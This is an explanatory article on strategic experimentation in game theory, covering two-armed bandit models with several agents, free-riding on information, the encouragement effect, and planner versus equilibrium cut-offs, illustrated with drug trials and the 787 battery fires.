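# Strategic experimentation and free-riding on information among competing agents

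## Several agents, one untested option

Strategic experimentation, a topic in game theory, concerns several agents who repeatedly choose between an option with a known payoff and an untested one, and who can learn from one another's trials. Economists had studied this choice for a single agent since the 1970s, and Bolton and Harris (1999) extended it to many agents in *Strategic Experimentation*. An agent that tries the untested option risks a lower payoff than the known option would give, but the result is useful to everyone who sees it. Each agent therefore has some reason to let another go first. Economists use the models to study how much agents still experiment and how far this falls short of what would be best for the group.

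### A new drug and a new battery

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) illustrates the problem with health authorities in different jurisdictions. An established drug cures a certain disease with a known probability. A new drug is either much more effective or little better than a placebo, and each authority must decide what fraction of its patients should get it. If results are freely available, each authority learns from the others' patients. When the new drug fails to help a run of patients, every authority becomes more pessimistic about it, including those that have given it to nobody. In the limiting case where a bad drug never cures anyone, a single cure anywhere proves to all of them that the new drug is the more effective one.

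Aircraft makers faced a similar choice over batteries, but the news was bad. Boeing fitted its 787 with lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than the older nickel-cadmium type but can be more volatile. On 7 January 2013 one caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and on 16 January another failed on a flight in Japan, which ended in an emergency landing. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, Boeing had expected a battery cell to overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the second incident. If Boeing's figure is a rate per aircraft, it implies a chance of about 1 in 74,000 of two ventings in that time, so anyone who had believed the figure had to revise it.

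Airbus was then developing its A350 with lithium-ion batteries from a different supplier. In a statement carried in Aviation Week's *Airbus activates “Plan B” for the A350 XWB batteries*, the company said it still considered its design safe, but the causes of the two incidents remained unexplained. It said it would go back to nickel-cadmium for the first aircraft in service. Three years later, the trade outlet FlightGlobal reported that Airbus had returned to lithium-ion, with a first delivery at the end of 2015. In between, US regulators had grounded the 787 for almost four months, Boeing had redesigned the installation, and another cell had vented in January 2014 without damaging the aircraft.

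Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, use the episode as their example of learning from failures, but it fits the theory only loosely. The two batteries differed in design, which limited what Airbus could infer from Boeing's fires. Airbus also said it dropped the new battery to give its programme certainty, so it may have feared delay as much as fire. Still, Boeing paid for the grounding and the redesign, and Airbus could look at Boeing's record both when it dropped the new battery and when it took it up again.

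### The two arms and the belief

The formal models reduce such cases to gambling on slot machines. A slot machine used to be called a one-armed bandit, so a choice between two machines is called a two-armed bandit. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes the strategic version, in which several players usually have identical machines and can watch the others as well as their own results.

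Keller and colleagues built the version that is easiest to solve. At every moment each agent has one unit of some resource (patients, drilling effort, money) and divides it between two arms. The safe arm yields s per unit of time. The risky arm is either good for every agent or bad for every agent. A bad risky arm yields nothing. A good one yields lump sums at random moments, at a rate λ if the agent gives it the whole resource. A lump sum is worth h on average, so a good risky arm yields an average of g = λh per unit of time. The safe arm is better than a bad risky arm but worse than a good one, so 0 < s < g. Experimenting means using the risky arm while its type is still unknown.

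Each lump sum is a breakthrough. Since a bad arm never produces one, the first breakthrough is conclusive news: it reveals by itself that the arm is good. Until it comes, the agents hold a belief p, the probability they give to the arm being good. Suppose that together they put K units of the resource on the risky arm for a short time dt, and nothing happens. A good arm would have produced nothing with probability 1 − Kλdt, a bad arm with certainty. Bayes' rule reweighs the two possibilities by how well each predicted what the agents saw, and it puts the new belief at

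p(1 − Kλdt) / (1 − p + p(1 − Kλdt)).

This simplifies to dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt. The belief falls while anyone experiments without success, stays constant when nobody experiments, and jumps to 1 at a breakthrough.

The decline in belief is easier to follow in odds. If one agent starts at even odds and uses only the risky arm for a time 1/λ, the average wait for a first success on a good arm, without seeing a success, the odds fall by a factor of e, to 0.37. The belief falls to 0.27. Two agents working side by side reach the same belief in half the time. Keller and colleagues therefore distinguish the intensity of experimentation (K, how much of the resource is on the risky arm at a given moment) from the amount (the total over time). If no breakthrough comes, the amount depends only on the agents' starting belief and the belief at which the last of them gave up. The intensity determines how long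 they took.

Agents also discount future payoffs at rate r, so a payoff at time t is worth e^(−rt) times its face value. Most of the results depend on r only through the ratio μ = r/λ, which compares the agents' impatience with how quickly a good arm produces evidence that it is good.

### When a lone agent gives up

An agent that places no value on learning compares only the current payoffs, s from the safe arm and gp from the risky one. It switches at the myopic cut-off, p = s/g.

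A patient agent goes on below that belief. Consider the last moment at which it still experiments. It gives up s − gp per unit of time. In return it has a chance λp per unit of time of a breakthrough, after which it would earn g instead of s for ever, an improvement with a present value of (g − s)/r. If nothing happens it stops, as it was about to do anyway, so the slightly lower belief does it no harm. At the cut-off the two sides balance:

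s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

Solving for p gives the one-agent cut-off,

p*₁ = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, use the same reasoning to find the cut-off in a discrete-time model. The cut-off is the belief at which an agent is indifferent between playing the safe arm forever and trying the risky arm exactly once more.

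Suppose the safe arm pays 50 a year, a good risky arm pays 100 a year on average, and r = λ, so that μ = 1. The myopic cut-off is then 1/2 and the one-agent cut-off is 1/3. Between the two, the agent tries the risky arm even though it expects to earn less during the trial than the safe arm would pay. At a belief of 0.4, the risky arm brings in 40 a year on average, 10 less than the safe arm. The agent gives up that 10 for a chance of learning that the risky arm is good, and so worth an extra 50 a year for ever. At this belief the chance is worth 20. At 1/3, the income given up has risen to 16.7 and the value of the chance has fallen to the same figure, so the agent stops.

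An agent that experiments has the option to keep the risky arm if a breakthrough comes and drop it if none does. At a belief of 1/2, either arm used forever is worth 50 a year, so a myopic agent is indifferent between them. Experimenting with the risky arm and dropping it if the belief falls to 1/3 is worth as much as a steady 56.25 a year.

The same plan often ends in a mistake. Starting from 1/2, the agent gives up after a time of 0.69/λ without a breakthrough. Half of all good arms will have produced nothing by then, so the agent abandons them, which is the right decision given what it knows. Keller and colleagues point out that such mistakes become rarer as the agent becomes more patient and as the safe payoff falls.

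The assumption r = λ means that news arrives rather slowly. If an agent discounts at 5% a year, a good arm takes twenty years on average to produce its first success. If news comes ten times faster and the average payoffs stay the same, the one-agent cut-off drops from 1/3 to 1/12. If it comes ten times more slowly, the cut-off rises to 0.48, almost the myopic value, because a discovery so far off is hardly worth giving up current payoffs for.

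### A second agent who sees every result

Suppose a second agent has its own copy of the two arms and sees all of the first agent's choices and their results. The first agent's trials don't change what the second earns from either arm, and affect it only by changing the belief they share. Economists call this an information externality, as opposed to a payoff externality, where one agent's action or success directly changes what another earns.

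Bolton and Harris write, "Information is therefore a public good". One person can use a public good without leaving less of it for others, and its provider cannot stop others from using it. A trial result has both properties once everyone can see it, but only the agent that ran the trial gave something up to get it.

Using the numbers above, suppose the belief starts at 0.4 and the first agent experiments alone until it falls to 1/3, while the second stays on the safe arm and watches. The first agent's position is worth a steady 51.25 a year and the second's is worth 54.4, because the second moves to the risky arm only after a breakthrough and bears none of the losses from failed trials. Both do better than the 50 they would have without any experiment, but the second agent gains three and a half times as much. This difference leads to the free-rider effect, in which an agent experiments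 less because others are experimenting now.

Below a belief of 1/3, the waste takes another form. At a belief of 0.3, one more moment of experimentation costs 20 and is worth 15 each to the agent that carries it out and to the onlooker. Neither agent will experiment for its own benefit alone, although the combined benefit of 30 exceeds the cost.

A planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for all the agents to maximise their joint payoff, would weigh the cost of a trial against its value to all of them. Renault and colleagues observe that two agents who take turns under a planner behave like a single agent that moves twice as often. Because less time passes between trials, this single agent has more reason to continue and stops at a lower belief. The planner is the benchmark for efficiency, but a narrow one, because it counts only the agents' payoffs. A planner for Boeing and Airbus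 would ignore passengers, except so far as accidents cost the two companies money.

Without a planner, each agent follows its own interest, and the usual prediction is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A strategy here is a rule that sets how much of the resource the agent puts on the risky arm at every possible belief. A set of such rules is an equilibrium if each is a best reply to the others, starting from any belief. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In the bandit models, the current belief summarizes these events.

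The Markov restriction rules out threats such as "if you sit out this month, I will sit out the next", because an agent may respond to another's actions only through their effect on the belief. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that once agents may respond to past conduct, fully efficient outcomes become possible in some of the models, including those in which all news comes from failures. Inefficiency in a Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore a result about agents who keep no account of each other's behaviour. That assumption is plausible for a crowd of strangers, but less so for two firms that have watched each other for decades.

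### What separates the models

How news arrives strongly affects experimentation. In the drug example the news is a success, and the belief that the arm is good falls while none arrives, so experimentation eventually stops unless there is a breakthrough. In the battery example the news is a breakdown, a costly failure at a random time, and every month without one raises the belief that the arm is good. Under a planner, a group that has started to experiment with such an arm continues until a breakdown occurs, or forever if none does. Hörner and Skrzypacz put both cases into one formula: if successes come at rate λ_G on a good arm and failures at rate λ_B on a bad one, the belief in the absence of news moves in proportion to −(λ_G − λ_B)p(1 − p), so it falls if λ_G is larger and rises if λ_B is larger. Keller and Rady show that the results for failures do not mirror those for successes. For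 example, the encouragement effect, where an agent experiments more because its results may lead others to experiment later, is present when a single failure is conclusive but absent from the Markov equilibria when a single success is. Bolton and Harris had worked with a third kind of news, a noisy stream of payoffs in which no single observation is conclusive.

The models also differ in what the agents observe. The two-agent example assumed that both actions and results are public. Firms may see each other's profits without knowing the techniques behind them, and consumers see what other people buy without knowing whether they liked it. When agents see only actions, an agent that keeps using the risky arm may have had a success, may still be experimenting, or may want the others to think it has succeeded. Hörner and Skrzypacz described this case in 2016 as largely unsolved. Renault and colleagues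 have since shown, for two agents in a discrete-time version of the exponential model, that private results lead to at least as much experimentation in equilibrium as public ones.

The incentive to experiment also depends on whether payoffs are rivalrous. A health authority loses nothing when patients recover in the next jurisdiction. Hörner and Skrzypacz also discuss joint projects in which one partner's breakthrough benefits everyone. Each partner then has a second reason to leave the work to others. Boeing and Airbus, however, sell to the same airlines. A firm that expects to lose customers to whoever first makes a lighter battery work has a reason to hurry that a health authority lacks, and this works against its reason to wait.

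## Learning from noisy payoffs in the Bolton–Harris model

Most untested options never give a signal as clear as the single cure in the drug example. A farmer who tries a new seed gets a somewhat better or worse harvest each year, and the weather may explain all the difference. Bolton and Harris built their model, which first circulated in 1993, for such cases.

As before, the agents divide their resource between a safe and a risky arm, and all choices and payoffs are public. The risky arm now has a constant average payoff rate, called its drift, which the agents cannot observe directly because Brownian noise is added to the payoffs. Over any period, this noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance proportional to the period's length, and it is independent of the noise in any non-overlapping period.

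As before, the safe arm pays 50 a year, a good risky arm pays 100 a year on average, a bad one pays nothing on average, and the agents discount at 5% a year. If the noise has a standard deviation of 447 over one year, a single year's payoff is very weak evidence of whether the risky arm is good. Over twenty years, a good arm earns 2,000 more than a bad one on average, and the standard deviation of the noise is also 2,000. Longer observation eventually reveals the arm's type because the gap in average earnings grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with the square root of time.

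The speed of learning depends on the signal-to-noise ratio ρ, which is the squared difference between the two average payoffs divided by the yearly variance of the noise. Here it is 0.05. If the agents together put K units of the resource on the risky arm, the variance of the change in their belief over a short time dt is

Kρp²(1 − p)²dt.

At a belief of 0.4, one agent's results typically move the belief by about 5 percentage points in a year. Four agents learn as much in one year as one agent would in four, which doubles the typical movement to about 11 points. The belief moves up and down rather than falling steadily until a success comes, and an agent can always hope that a little more evidence will make the arm look better.

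### What a trial costs and what it is worth

The immediate cost of a trial is still c(p) = s − gp per unit of time, or 10 a year at a belief of 0.4.

Experimenting is valuable because the agent can act on the result. Suppose a lone agent has a belief of 0.4, which makes its position worth a steady 51.25 a year. A year of trials will typically move its belief to about 0.45 or about 0.35. Its position is worth 53.6 at the higher belief and 50.1 at the lower one, because it can always fall back on the safe arm. The average is 51.8, so good news raises the value by more than bad news lowers it. A permanent gain of almost 0.6 a year is worth a little over 11 today, and the year of trials costs 10, so the agent keeps experimenting.

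In continuous time, the benefit of one unit of effort is

b(p) = (ρ/2r) p²(1 − p)² v″(p),

where v(p) is the value of the agent's position, expressed as a steady yearly income, and v″ measures how strongly the graph of v curves upwards. If v were a straight line, good and bad news would cancel out and information would be worth nothing. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, write the agent's whole problem in these terms, for a family of models that includes the one with pure Brownian noise:

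v(p) = s + K₋b(p) + max k[b(p) − c(p)].

Here k is the agent's own effort on the risky arm and K₋ is the total effort of the others. The agent gets b from every unit of effort, no matter whose it is, but incurs c only for its own. It therefore uses the risky arm if b exceeds c and the safe arm if c exceeds b. A lone agent at 0.4 has a benefit of 11.25 and a cost of 10, which gives 50 + 11.25 − 10 = 51.25, the value stated above.

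With two agents at a belief of 0.4, a planner has both use the risky arm. Under that plan, one more unit of effort costs 10 and is worth about 6.6 to each agent, or 13.1 to the pair, so neither agent would follow the plan out of self-interest. Hörner and colleagues use this comparison to show that no Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient.

One can also see from the equation how the effort of others discourages an agent. A little algebra turns the condition b > c into

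v(p) > s + K₋c(p).

An agent experiments only if its position is worth more than a threshold, which rises with the other agents' effort. This rise is the free-rider effect. At a belief of 0.4 that the risky arm is good, the threshold is 60 with one other agent working at full effort. With nine others at full effort it is 140, which is more than a good arm pays, so the agent would stay on the safe arm whatever its position was worth. But if every agent reasons this way, the nine others won't work at full effort either, so equilibrium effort must be somewhere between zero and full effort.

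### How later trials by others encourage an agent

Suppose all the other agents follow the lone agent's rule, using the risky arm above a belief of 1/3 and the safe arm below it. Hörner and Skrzypacz work out the best reply to this rule in a model where the news is a failure, and the same reasoning applies to Brownian noise.

When the belief is just above 1/3, the others are experimenting, and the agent does best to use the safe arm and learn from their results. Just below 1/3, nobody is experimenting, so the belief does not change. If the agent now tries the risky arm for a while and does well, the belief rises past 1/3 and the others start again, so the agent can learn from their results without experimenting itself. A lone agent would be indifferent at 1/3 even without this benefit. The encouragement effect is the resulting extra incentive to experiment: an agent that can bring others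 back strictly prefers to continue, at least at beliefs slightly below 1/3.

Brownian noise makes the incentive especially strong near a belief of 1/3. If an agent cuts a trial to a quarter of its length, the cost also falls to a quarter, but the typical movement of the belief falls only to a half. At 1/3, any upward movement brings the other agents back to experimenting and immediately raises the value of the agent's position, so a short enough trial is always worth its cost.

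Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for the encouragement effect. An agent's trial must make others more likely to experiment later, and the agent must benefit from their later experiments. The first condition fails if the others have left for good, because nothing the agent finds will bring them back, so it has the same incentive to experiment as it would alone. The second fails when one success is conclusive, because the success that would bring the others back also settles the question, and the agent gains nothing from their later trials.

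Bolton and Harris describe the agent as experimenting more now so that the others' information arrives sooner. Only an impatient agent gains from the earlier arrival.

### The symmetric equilibrium

The two effects oppose each other, so finding their net effect requires working out the equilibrium. Bolton and Harris did this for symmetric equilibria, in which all agents use the same strategy. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the model has no closed-form solution, but that Bolton and Harris proved there is exactly one such equilibrium and established how it varies with the parameters.

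In that equilibrium, the agents use only the risky arm when they are optimistic and only the safe arm when they are pessimistic. At beliefs in between, they divide the resource between the two arms. They could not all switch at a single belief, because each agent would then want to use the safe arm just above that belief and the risky arm just below it. Instead, each agent uses the risky arm just enough that the others' benefit from a further trial equals the payoff they would give up for it, so all of them are willing to divide the resource in the same way.

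Hörner and colleagues give a numerical example with five agents, in which the risky arm produces both lump sums and Brownian noise. A planner would stop all experiments at a belief of 0.27, and a lone agent would stop at 0.45. In the symmetric equilibrium, the five agents stop at 0.40 and experiment at full effort only above 0.53. The encouragement effect therefore closes 0.05 of the 0.18 gap between the lone agent and the planner. Hörner and colleagues call the result a double inefficiency because the agents stop too early and also experiment too little over a middle range of beliefs.

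For pure Brownian noise, a numerical solution of the equations with the payoffs used above gives the following.

| Number of agents | Planner stops at | Agents stop at | Total effort at belief 0.4 | Worth to each agent at 0.4 | Worth to each under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.43 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.303 | 0.35 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

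At a belief of 0.4, each of ten agents puts 3.5% of its resource into experimenting, so together they experiment about a third as much as one agent would on its own. They are still better off than a lone agent because they share the burden of experimenting, but they forgo most of what they could gain by working together.

The third column shows a weak encouragement effect. Two agents keep experimenting at beliefs below 1/3, where a single agent would stop, but at 1/3 each already devotes less than 1% of its resource to experimenting. Adding more agents hardly helps. In this example, the belief at which they stop stays close to 0.30 however many there are, while the planner's falls towards zero. Li (2021) notes in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* that Bolton and Harris showed that the free-rider effect dominates in large groups. At any belief below the myopic cut-off, each agent's effort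 in the symmetric equilibrium tends to zero as the group grows.

These results cover agents who all behave alike. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, it was still unknown in 2016 whether the discounted Brownian model had any asymmetric Markov equilibria. Keller and Rady studied a model in which both good and bad arms produce lump-sum successes, but good arms produce them more often. They showed that the encouragement effect occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of that model, symmetric or not. Hörner and colleagues found efficient non-Markov equilibria in the Brownian case too.

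### Agents who do not discount

Discounting makes the model hard to solve because it makes an agent's best choice depend on the value of its position, which in turn depends on what everyone will do later. Bolton and Harris removed this dependence by dropping discounting in a sequel published in 2000. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) extended the solution to payoffs that mix steady noise with sudden gains and losses, and to risky arms of more than two types.

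An agent that doesn't discount cannot add up its payoffs, because the sum is infinite, so Keller and Rady have it minimise its total expected shortfall against an agent that knows the truth. They also assume a free background signal, as informative as k₀ units of effort on a risky arm. For a research team, this might be what other people publish. Without the signal, the total shortfall could also be infinite, because the agents might never learn the truth or might learn it too slowly.

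An agent that knew the type of the arm would expect to earn f(p) = pg + (1 − p)s. An uninformed agent with effort k falls short of this by f(p) − s + k(s − gp) per unit of time, while information comes in at a rate proportional to k₀ + K₋ + k. Since delay costs it nothing as such, the agent picks the effort that minimises the shortfall per unit of information. More effort lowers that ratio if

I(p) = (f(p) − s) / (s − gp)

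is greater than k₀ + K₋, the amount of information that arrives without the agent's help. I(p), which Keller and Rady call the incentive to experiment, divides what the agent loses by not knowing the type by what a trial costs. Above the myopic cut-off a trial costs nothing, and they set I(p) to infinity.

In a symmetric equilibrium with N agents the others' effort is (N − 1)k, and each agent's effort follows at once:

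- k = 0 if I(p) ≤ k₀;
- k = (I(p) − k₀)/(N − 1) if I(p) lies between k₀ and k₀ + N − 1;
- k = 1 if I(p) ≥ k₀ + N − 1.

This solution does not depend on the precise form of the noise. Any two risky arms with the same average payoffs lead to the same effort at the same belief, although the belief moves faster when the payoffs are more informative.

In the running example, at a belief of 0.4, an informed agent would expect 70 a year, so ignorance costs 20, a trial costs 10 and I = 20/10 = 2. If k₀ = 0.2, two agents both work at full effort, since 2 is more than 1.2. Four agents put in 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total, and ten put in 0.2 each, or 2.0 in total, so the group of ten experiments less than the group of four. A planner would use all four units of effort with four agents and all ten with ten.

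The agents also free-ride on the background signal. In this example, if k₀ rises from 0.2 to 1, four agents each cut their effort from 0.6 to 0.33. The total flow of information, including the signal, then falls from 2.6 to 2.33, so the agents learn more slowly even though the free signal has improved.

All experimentation stops where I(p) = k₀, which for k₀ = 0.2 is a belief of 1/7. This cut-off is the same for one, four or ten agents, so no agent experiments longer to get the others to resume. A planner for four agents would continue down to a belief of about 0.045. A trial today may well get the others to resume sooner, but the encouragement effect disappears because agents that don't discount gain nothing from earlier information. In the algebra, the value of an agent's position drops out of its choice of effort, and others' future trials could have affected that choice only through this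 value.

The undiscounted model is therefore convenient for studying free-riding, but it leaves out the one force in the 1999 model that counteracts free-riding. It is not obvious from the formula alone how well the model approximates the behavior of agents who discount a little, because the background signal also contributes to the result.

### When exploration creates new options

In all these models the options exist from the start and the agents only have to find out which is better, so even perfect information has limited value. Li removes this limit by letting exploration create new technologies.

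In Li's model, agents begin with one known technology, and untested ones lie along a line beyond it. At each moment, every agent divides its resource between using the best technology found so far and exploring further along the line. Quality varies along the line like a Brownian path, so neighbouring technologies are of similar quality, and small differences in quality change payoffs proportionally. Exploration yields no payoff, but everyone can use what it uncovers. Each agent therefore benefits from the others' discoveries as well as their information, so it has more to free-ride on than in the two-armed model.

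The agents watch the gap between the best technology so far and the latest one. A wide gap means that recent exploration has gone badly and that new technologies would have to improve a lot on the latest one before they surpassed the best. A planner would explore until the gap reached some limit, and would set a wider limit for a larger group.

Li finds an encouragement effect in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game: at least one agent keeps exploring at gaps where a lone agent would stop. No agent always free-rides, because one that did would gain by exploring at the point where the others had stopped, which could narrow the gap and draw them back in. In the only symmetric equilibrium, agents explore more slowly as results get worse but never stop altogether.

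Unlike in the two-armed model, spillovers here also encourage exploration, because more agents uncover technologies faster and the prospect of better technologies later is a reason to explore harder now. This encouragement offsets part of the free-riding, and Li shows that it can outweigh free-riding as the group grows. For that to happen, the average payoff of untested technologies has to rise with their distance from the known ones, and the agents have to be patient enough.

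The conditions are narrow. When average payoffs rise along the line, they remain finite only if the number of agents is below a ceiling, and encouragement prevails as the number approaches that ceiling. Li allows fractional numbers of agents in order to take this limit. If quality has no downward trend along the line, the formulas give a ceiling below two for any agents patient enough to meet the conditions. The ceiling exceeds five only if quality trends downwards so strongly that the average payoff barely rises.

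When the conditions fail, additional agents eventually stop affecting anyone's payoff. Each newcomer's effort only replaces effort that the others withdraw, and total exploration falls.

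## Learning from a first success in the exponential model

In the exponential model of Keller and colleagues, unlike in the Brownian model, a single success proves that the risky option is good. Until a success occurs, the belief that the option is good can only fall, following dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt. This makes the equations simple enough to solve exactly, so Keller and colleagues could also study agents who behave differently from one another. Bolton and Harris had not attempted this in the discounted Brownian model because of its technical difficulty.

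### How long a group should go on

A lone agent stops when the income it gives up, s − gp, has risen to the value of a possible breakthrough, λp(g − s)/r. In a group of N agents, one breakthrough lets every agent earn g instead of s, so a planner counts its value N times. Setting s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r and solving for p gives the planner's cut-off,

p*_N = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

The planner has all agents use only the risky arm above this belief and only the safe arm below it. In the running example (s = 50, g = 100 and r = λ, so μ = 1), the formula reduces to 1/(N + 2). A lone agent stops using the risky arm at a belief of 1/3, a planner for two agents at 1/4 and a planner for ten at 1/12.

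A lower stopping belief means a larger amount of experimentation if no breakthrough comes. Write Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p for the odds against the arm being good. Keller and colleagues show that a group that starts at belief p₀ and gives up at p_c has by then put an amount

A = (ln Ω(p_c) − ln Ω(p₀)) / λ

of its resource on the risky arm. A good arm produces nothing during that amount of experimentation with probability e^(−λA), which is simply Ω(p₀)/Ω(p_c). Starting from a belief of 1/2, the chance of giving up on a good arm falls from the lone agent's 1/2 to 1/3 under a planner for two agents and 1/11 under a planner for ten.

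The larger group is both more thorough and faster. If the agents discount at 5% a year, so that a good arm takes one agent twenty years on average to produce its first success, a lone agent who sees no success gives up after 13.9 years. Without a success, two agents under a planner reach their lower cut-off after 11 years, and ten reach theirs in less than five.

### What equal agents do without a planner

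Keller and colleagues prove that without a planner there is exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In it, agents stop experimenting at the lone agent's cut-off, however many of them there are, and so experiment less thoroughly than they would under a planner. The table gives the results for the running example, with a starting belief of 1/2.

| Number of agents | Planner stops at | Planner's chance of giving up on a good arm | Agents stop at | Agents' chance of giving up on a good arm | Agents' full effort ends at |
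|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/11 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.492 |

As in the Brownian model, the agents divide their resource between the arms over a middle range of beliefs. Two agents use only the risky arm until the belief has fallen to about 0.456. From there down to 1/3, each puts a fraction

k(p) = (W(p) − s) / ((N − 1)(s − gp))

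of its resource on the risky arm, where W(p) is the value of its position as a steady yearly income. At a belief of 0.4, W is 51.4 and each of two agents puts in 0.14, or 0.27 together. With ten agents each puts in 0.015, or 0.15 together, so ten agents experiment little more than half as much as two.

The value W in this range does not depend on the number of agents either. At 0.4, an agent's position is worth 51.4 a year whether there are two agents or ten, compared with 51.25 for an agent alone. A planner would raise it to 54.1 with two agents and 62.3 with ten.

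The graph of W meets the safe payoff at 1/3 with zero slope, so the intensity shrinks with the square of the belief's distance from 1/3, and the belief never gets there. If a success takes twenty years on average and none comes, a lone agent's belief falls from 1/2 to 0.4 in about eight years, and to 0.36 in eleven and a half. Two agents in the symmetric equilibrium take about nine years to reach 0.4 and about 47 to reach 0.36, so adding the second agent slows the arrival of evidence. Because the belief never reaches 1/3, the 1/2 chance that the agents give up on a good arm is the chance that no breakthrough ever comes.

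### Why a second agent adds nothing to the total

The encouragement effect is absent here because an agent that has had a conclusive success has nothing left to learn from the others. At 1/3, an agent therefore makes the same calculation it would make alone.

Keller and colleagues extend the result to asymmetric equilibria in which each agent uses one arm at a time and changes arms a finite number of times. The last agent to experiment in any such equilibrium can expect no further information from the others, so it stops at the same belief as a lone agent would. All these equilibria therefore produce the same amount of experimentation.

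Agents stop experimenting once their belief falls below the lone agent's cut-off, even when they can use threats, which the Markov restriction rules out. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) show this in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, using a discrete-time version of the model in which everyone sees all payoffs. The result holds in every Nash equilibrium, and the total number of trials differs by at most one from the number a lone agent would run.

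A threat to stop experimenting fails here. Hörner and colleagues point out that a conclusive success leads everyone to use the risky arm forever, so nobody would carry out a punishment after good news. Threats can still affect how fast the players experiment. For a model of competing research firms built on the exponential one, Hörner and colleagues report that if each firm's research benefits the others on balance, the firms work at full intensity in the best equilibrium with threats, but only down to the cut-off of the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

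The upper bound on the total is thus more robust than most results in this literature, as long as successes are conclusive and public. It does not hold when agents keep their results private, the case that Renault and colleagues examine.

### Pioneers and free-riders

Keller and colleagues show that two or more equal agents cannot all use simple cut-offs in equilibrium, as a lone agent does.

Suppose two agents each used a cut-off. They could not share the same one, because just above it each would rather let the other experiment. So one of them, A, must stop first, leaving B to experiment alone until the belief falls to 1/3. B bears the whole cost of this last stretch, so at every belief along it A's position is worth more than B's. As in the Brownian model, an agent is willing to experiment alongside one other only if its position is worth more than s + (s − gp). A's position reaches this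 threshold at a belief of 0.436, where it is worth 56.4 a year. Above that belief, A experiments whatever B does. But B's position is worth only 52.7 at 0.436, so just above that belief B does better to pause while A experiments. This contradicts the assumption that B experiments at every belief above 1/3.

The agents have to swap roles instead. In the most unequal equilibrium with a finite number of swaps, both experiment until the belief falls from its starting value of 1/2 to 0.458. A then continues alone as the pioneer until the belief reaches 0.436, when B takes over and A becomes the free-rider. B experiments alone until the belief reaches 1/3, and then both give up. If no breakthrough comes, the three stretches last 1.7, 1.7 and 8.7 years.

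Experimentation ends after twelve years, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium the agents keep experimenting forever in ever smaller amounts. The total amount of experimentation is the same in the limit, so the whole gain comes from speed. At a belief of 0.4, the two positions are worth 52.8 a year on average, compared with 51.4 in the symmetric equilibrium.

Swapping more often helps further, because it brings the values of the two positions closer together and makes both agents willing to experiment at lower beliefs. With very frequent swaps, both work until the belief falls to about 0.449 rather than 0.458. The improvement is small, but swapping also spreads the burden. In the most unequal equilibrium, at a belief of 0.4, B's position is worth 51.25, slightly less than it would get from sharing the work symmetrically, while A's is worth 54.4. The theory does not determine who gets which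 role, and with over 3 a year at stake, real agents might argue over the roles. Keller and colleagues show that with enough swaps, both agents do better than in the symmetric equilibrium at all beliefs except those in an arbitrarily small range just above 1/3.

Taking turns works better than splitting the work evenly at each moment, and Keller and Rady explain this by what happens when an agent shirks. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone experiments a little, shirking slows the fall in the belief. The others experiment more at higher beliefs, so the shirker is rewarded with more work from them than they would otherwise have done. When agents take turns, an agent that stops during its own turn is penalized, because the belief stays where it is and the next agent takes over later.

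### Turns that never end

All these arrangements stop at 1/3 because some agent has to take the last turn. Keller and colleagues found that agents can continue past 1/3 if there is no last turn.

At a belief of 0.3, a trial costs 20 and is worth 15 to each of two agents. An agent that experiments alone loses 5 per unit of time, while the other gains 15. An agent will still take a turn if it expects the other to follow with a turn at least a third as long, because the free ride then makes up for the loss. The other agent will take that turn if it expects another in return, and so on. Each turn can be shorter than the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

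The bargain gets worse as the belief falls. At 1/4, the planner's cut-off for two agents, a trial costs 25 and is worth 12.5 to each, so the next turn would have to be as long as the last rather than shorter. The agents can therefore bring the belief as close to 1/4 as they like but never reach it. Keller and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of agents.

The agents don't need threats to keep taking turns, because an agent that skips its turn leaves the belief too high for the other's turn to begin and so loses the free ride it was waiting for. The value of a lone experimenter's position can rise while its trials are failing, because its next free ride is getting closer. Keller and Rady call this an anticipation effect. Economists had found a similar pattern in the financing of public projects, where contributors may give smaller and smaller amounts so that no one is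 ever the last to pay.

This nearly solves the problem of how much the agents experiment. Starting from a belief of 1/2, two agents would give up on a good arm with a probability only slightly above 1/3, rather than 1/2. But they would still experiment too slowly. Only one of them experiments at a time while the belief is between 1/3 and 1/4, so without a breakthrough it takes about eight years to fall that far. A planner would have both experiment, which would take four years.

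This result probably has little bearing on real agents, though. Hörner and colleagues call these equilibria "continuous-time quirks" and note that they have no counterpart in discrete time. Heidhues, Rady and Strack's limit of one trial more than a lone agent would run supports the same conclusion. A health authority can't treat ever smaller fractions of a patient, and an oil company can't drill ever smaller fractions of a well. When trials have a minimum size, there is a last one, and the agent due to run it has no reason to do so.

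### When a success is only suggestive

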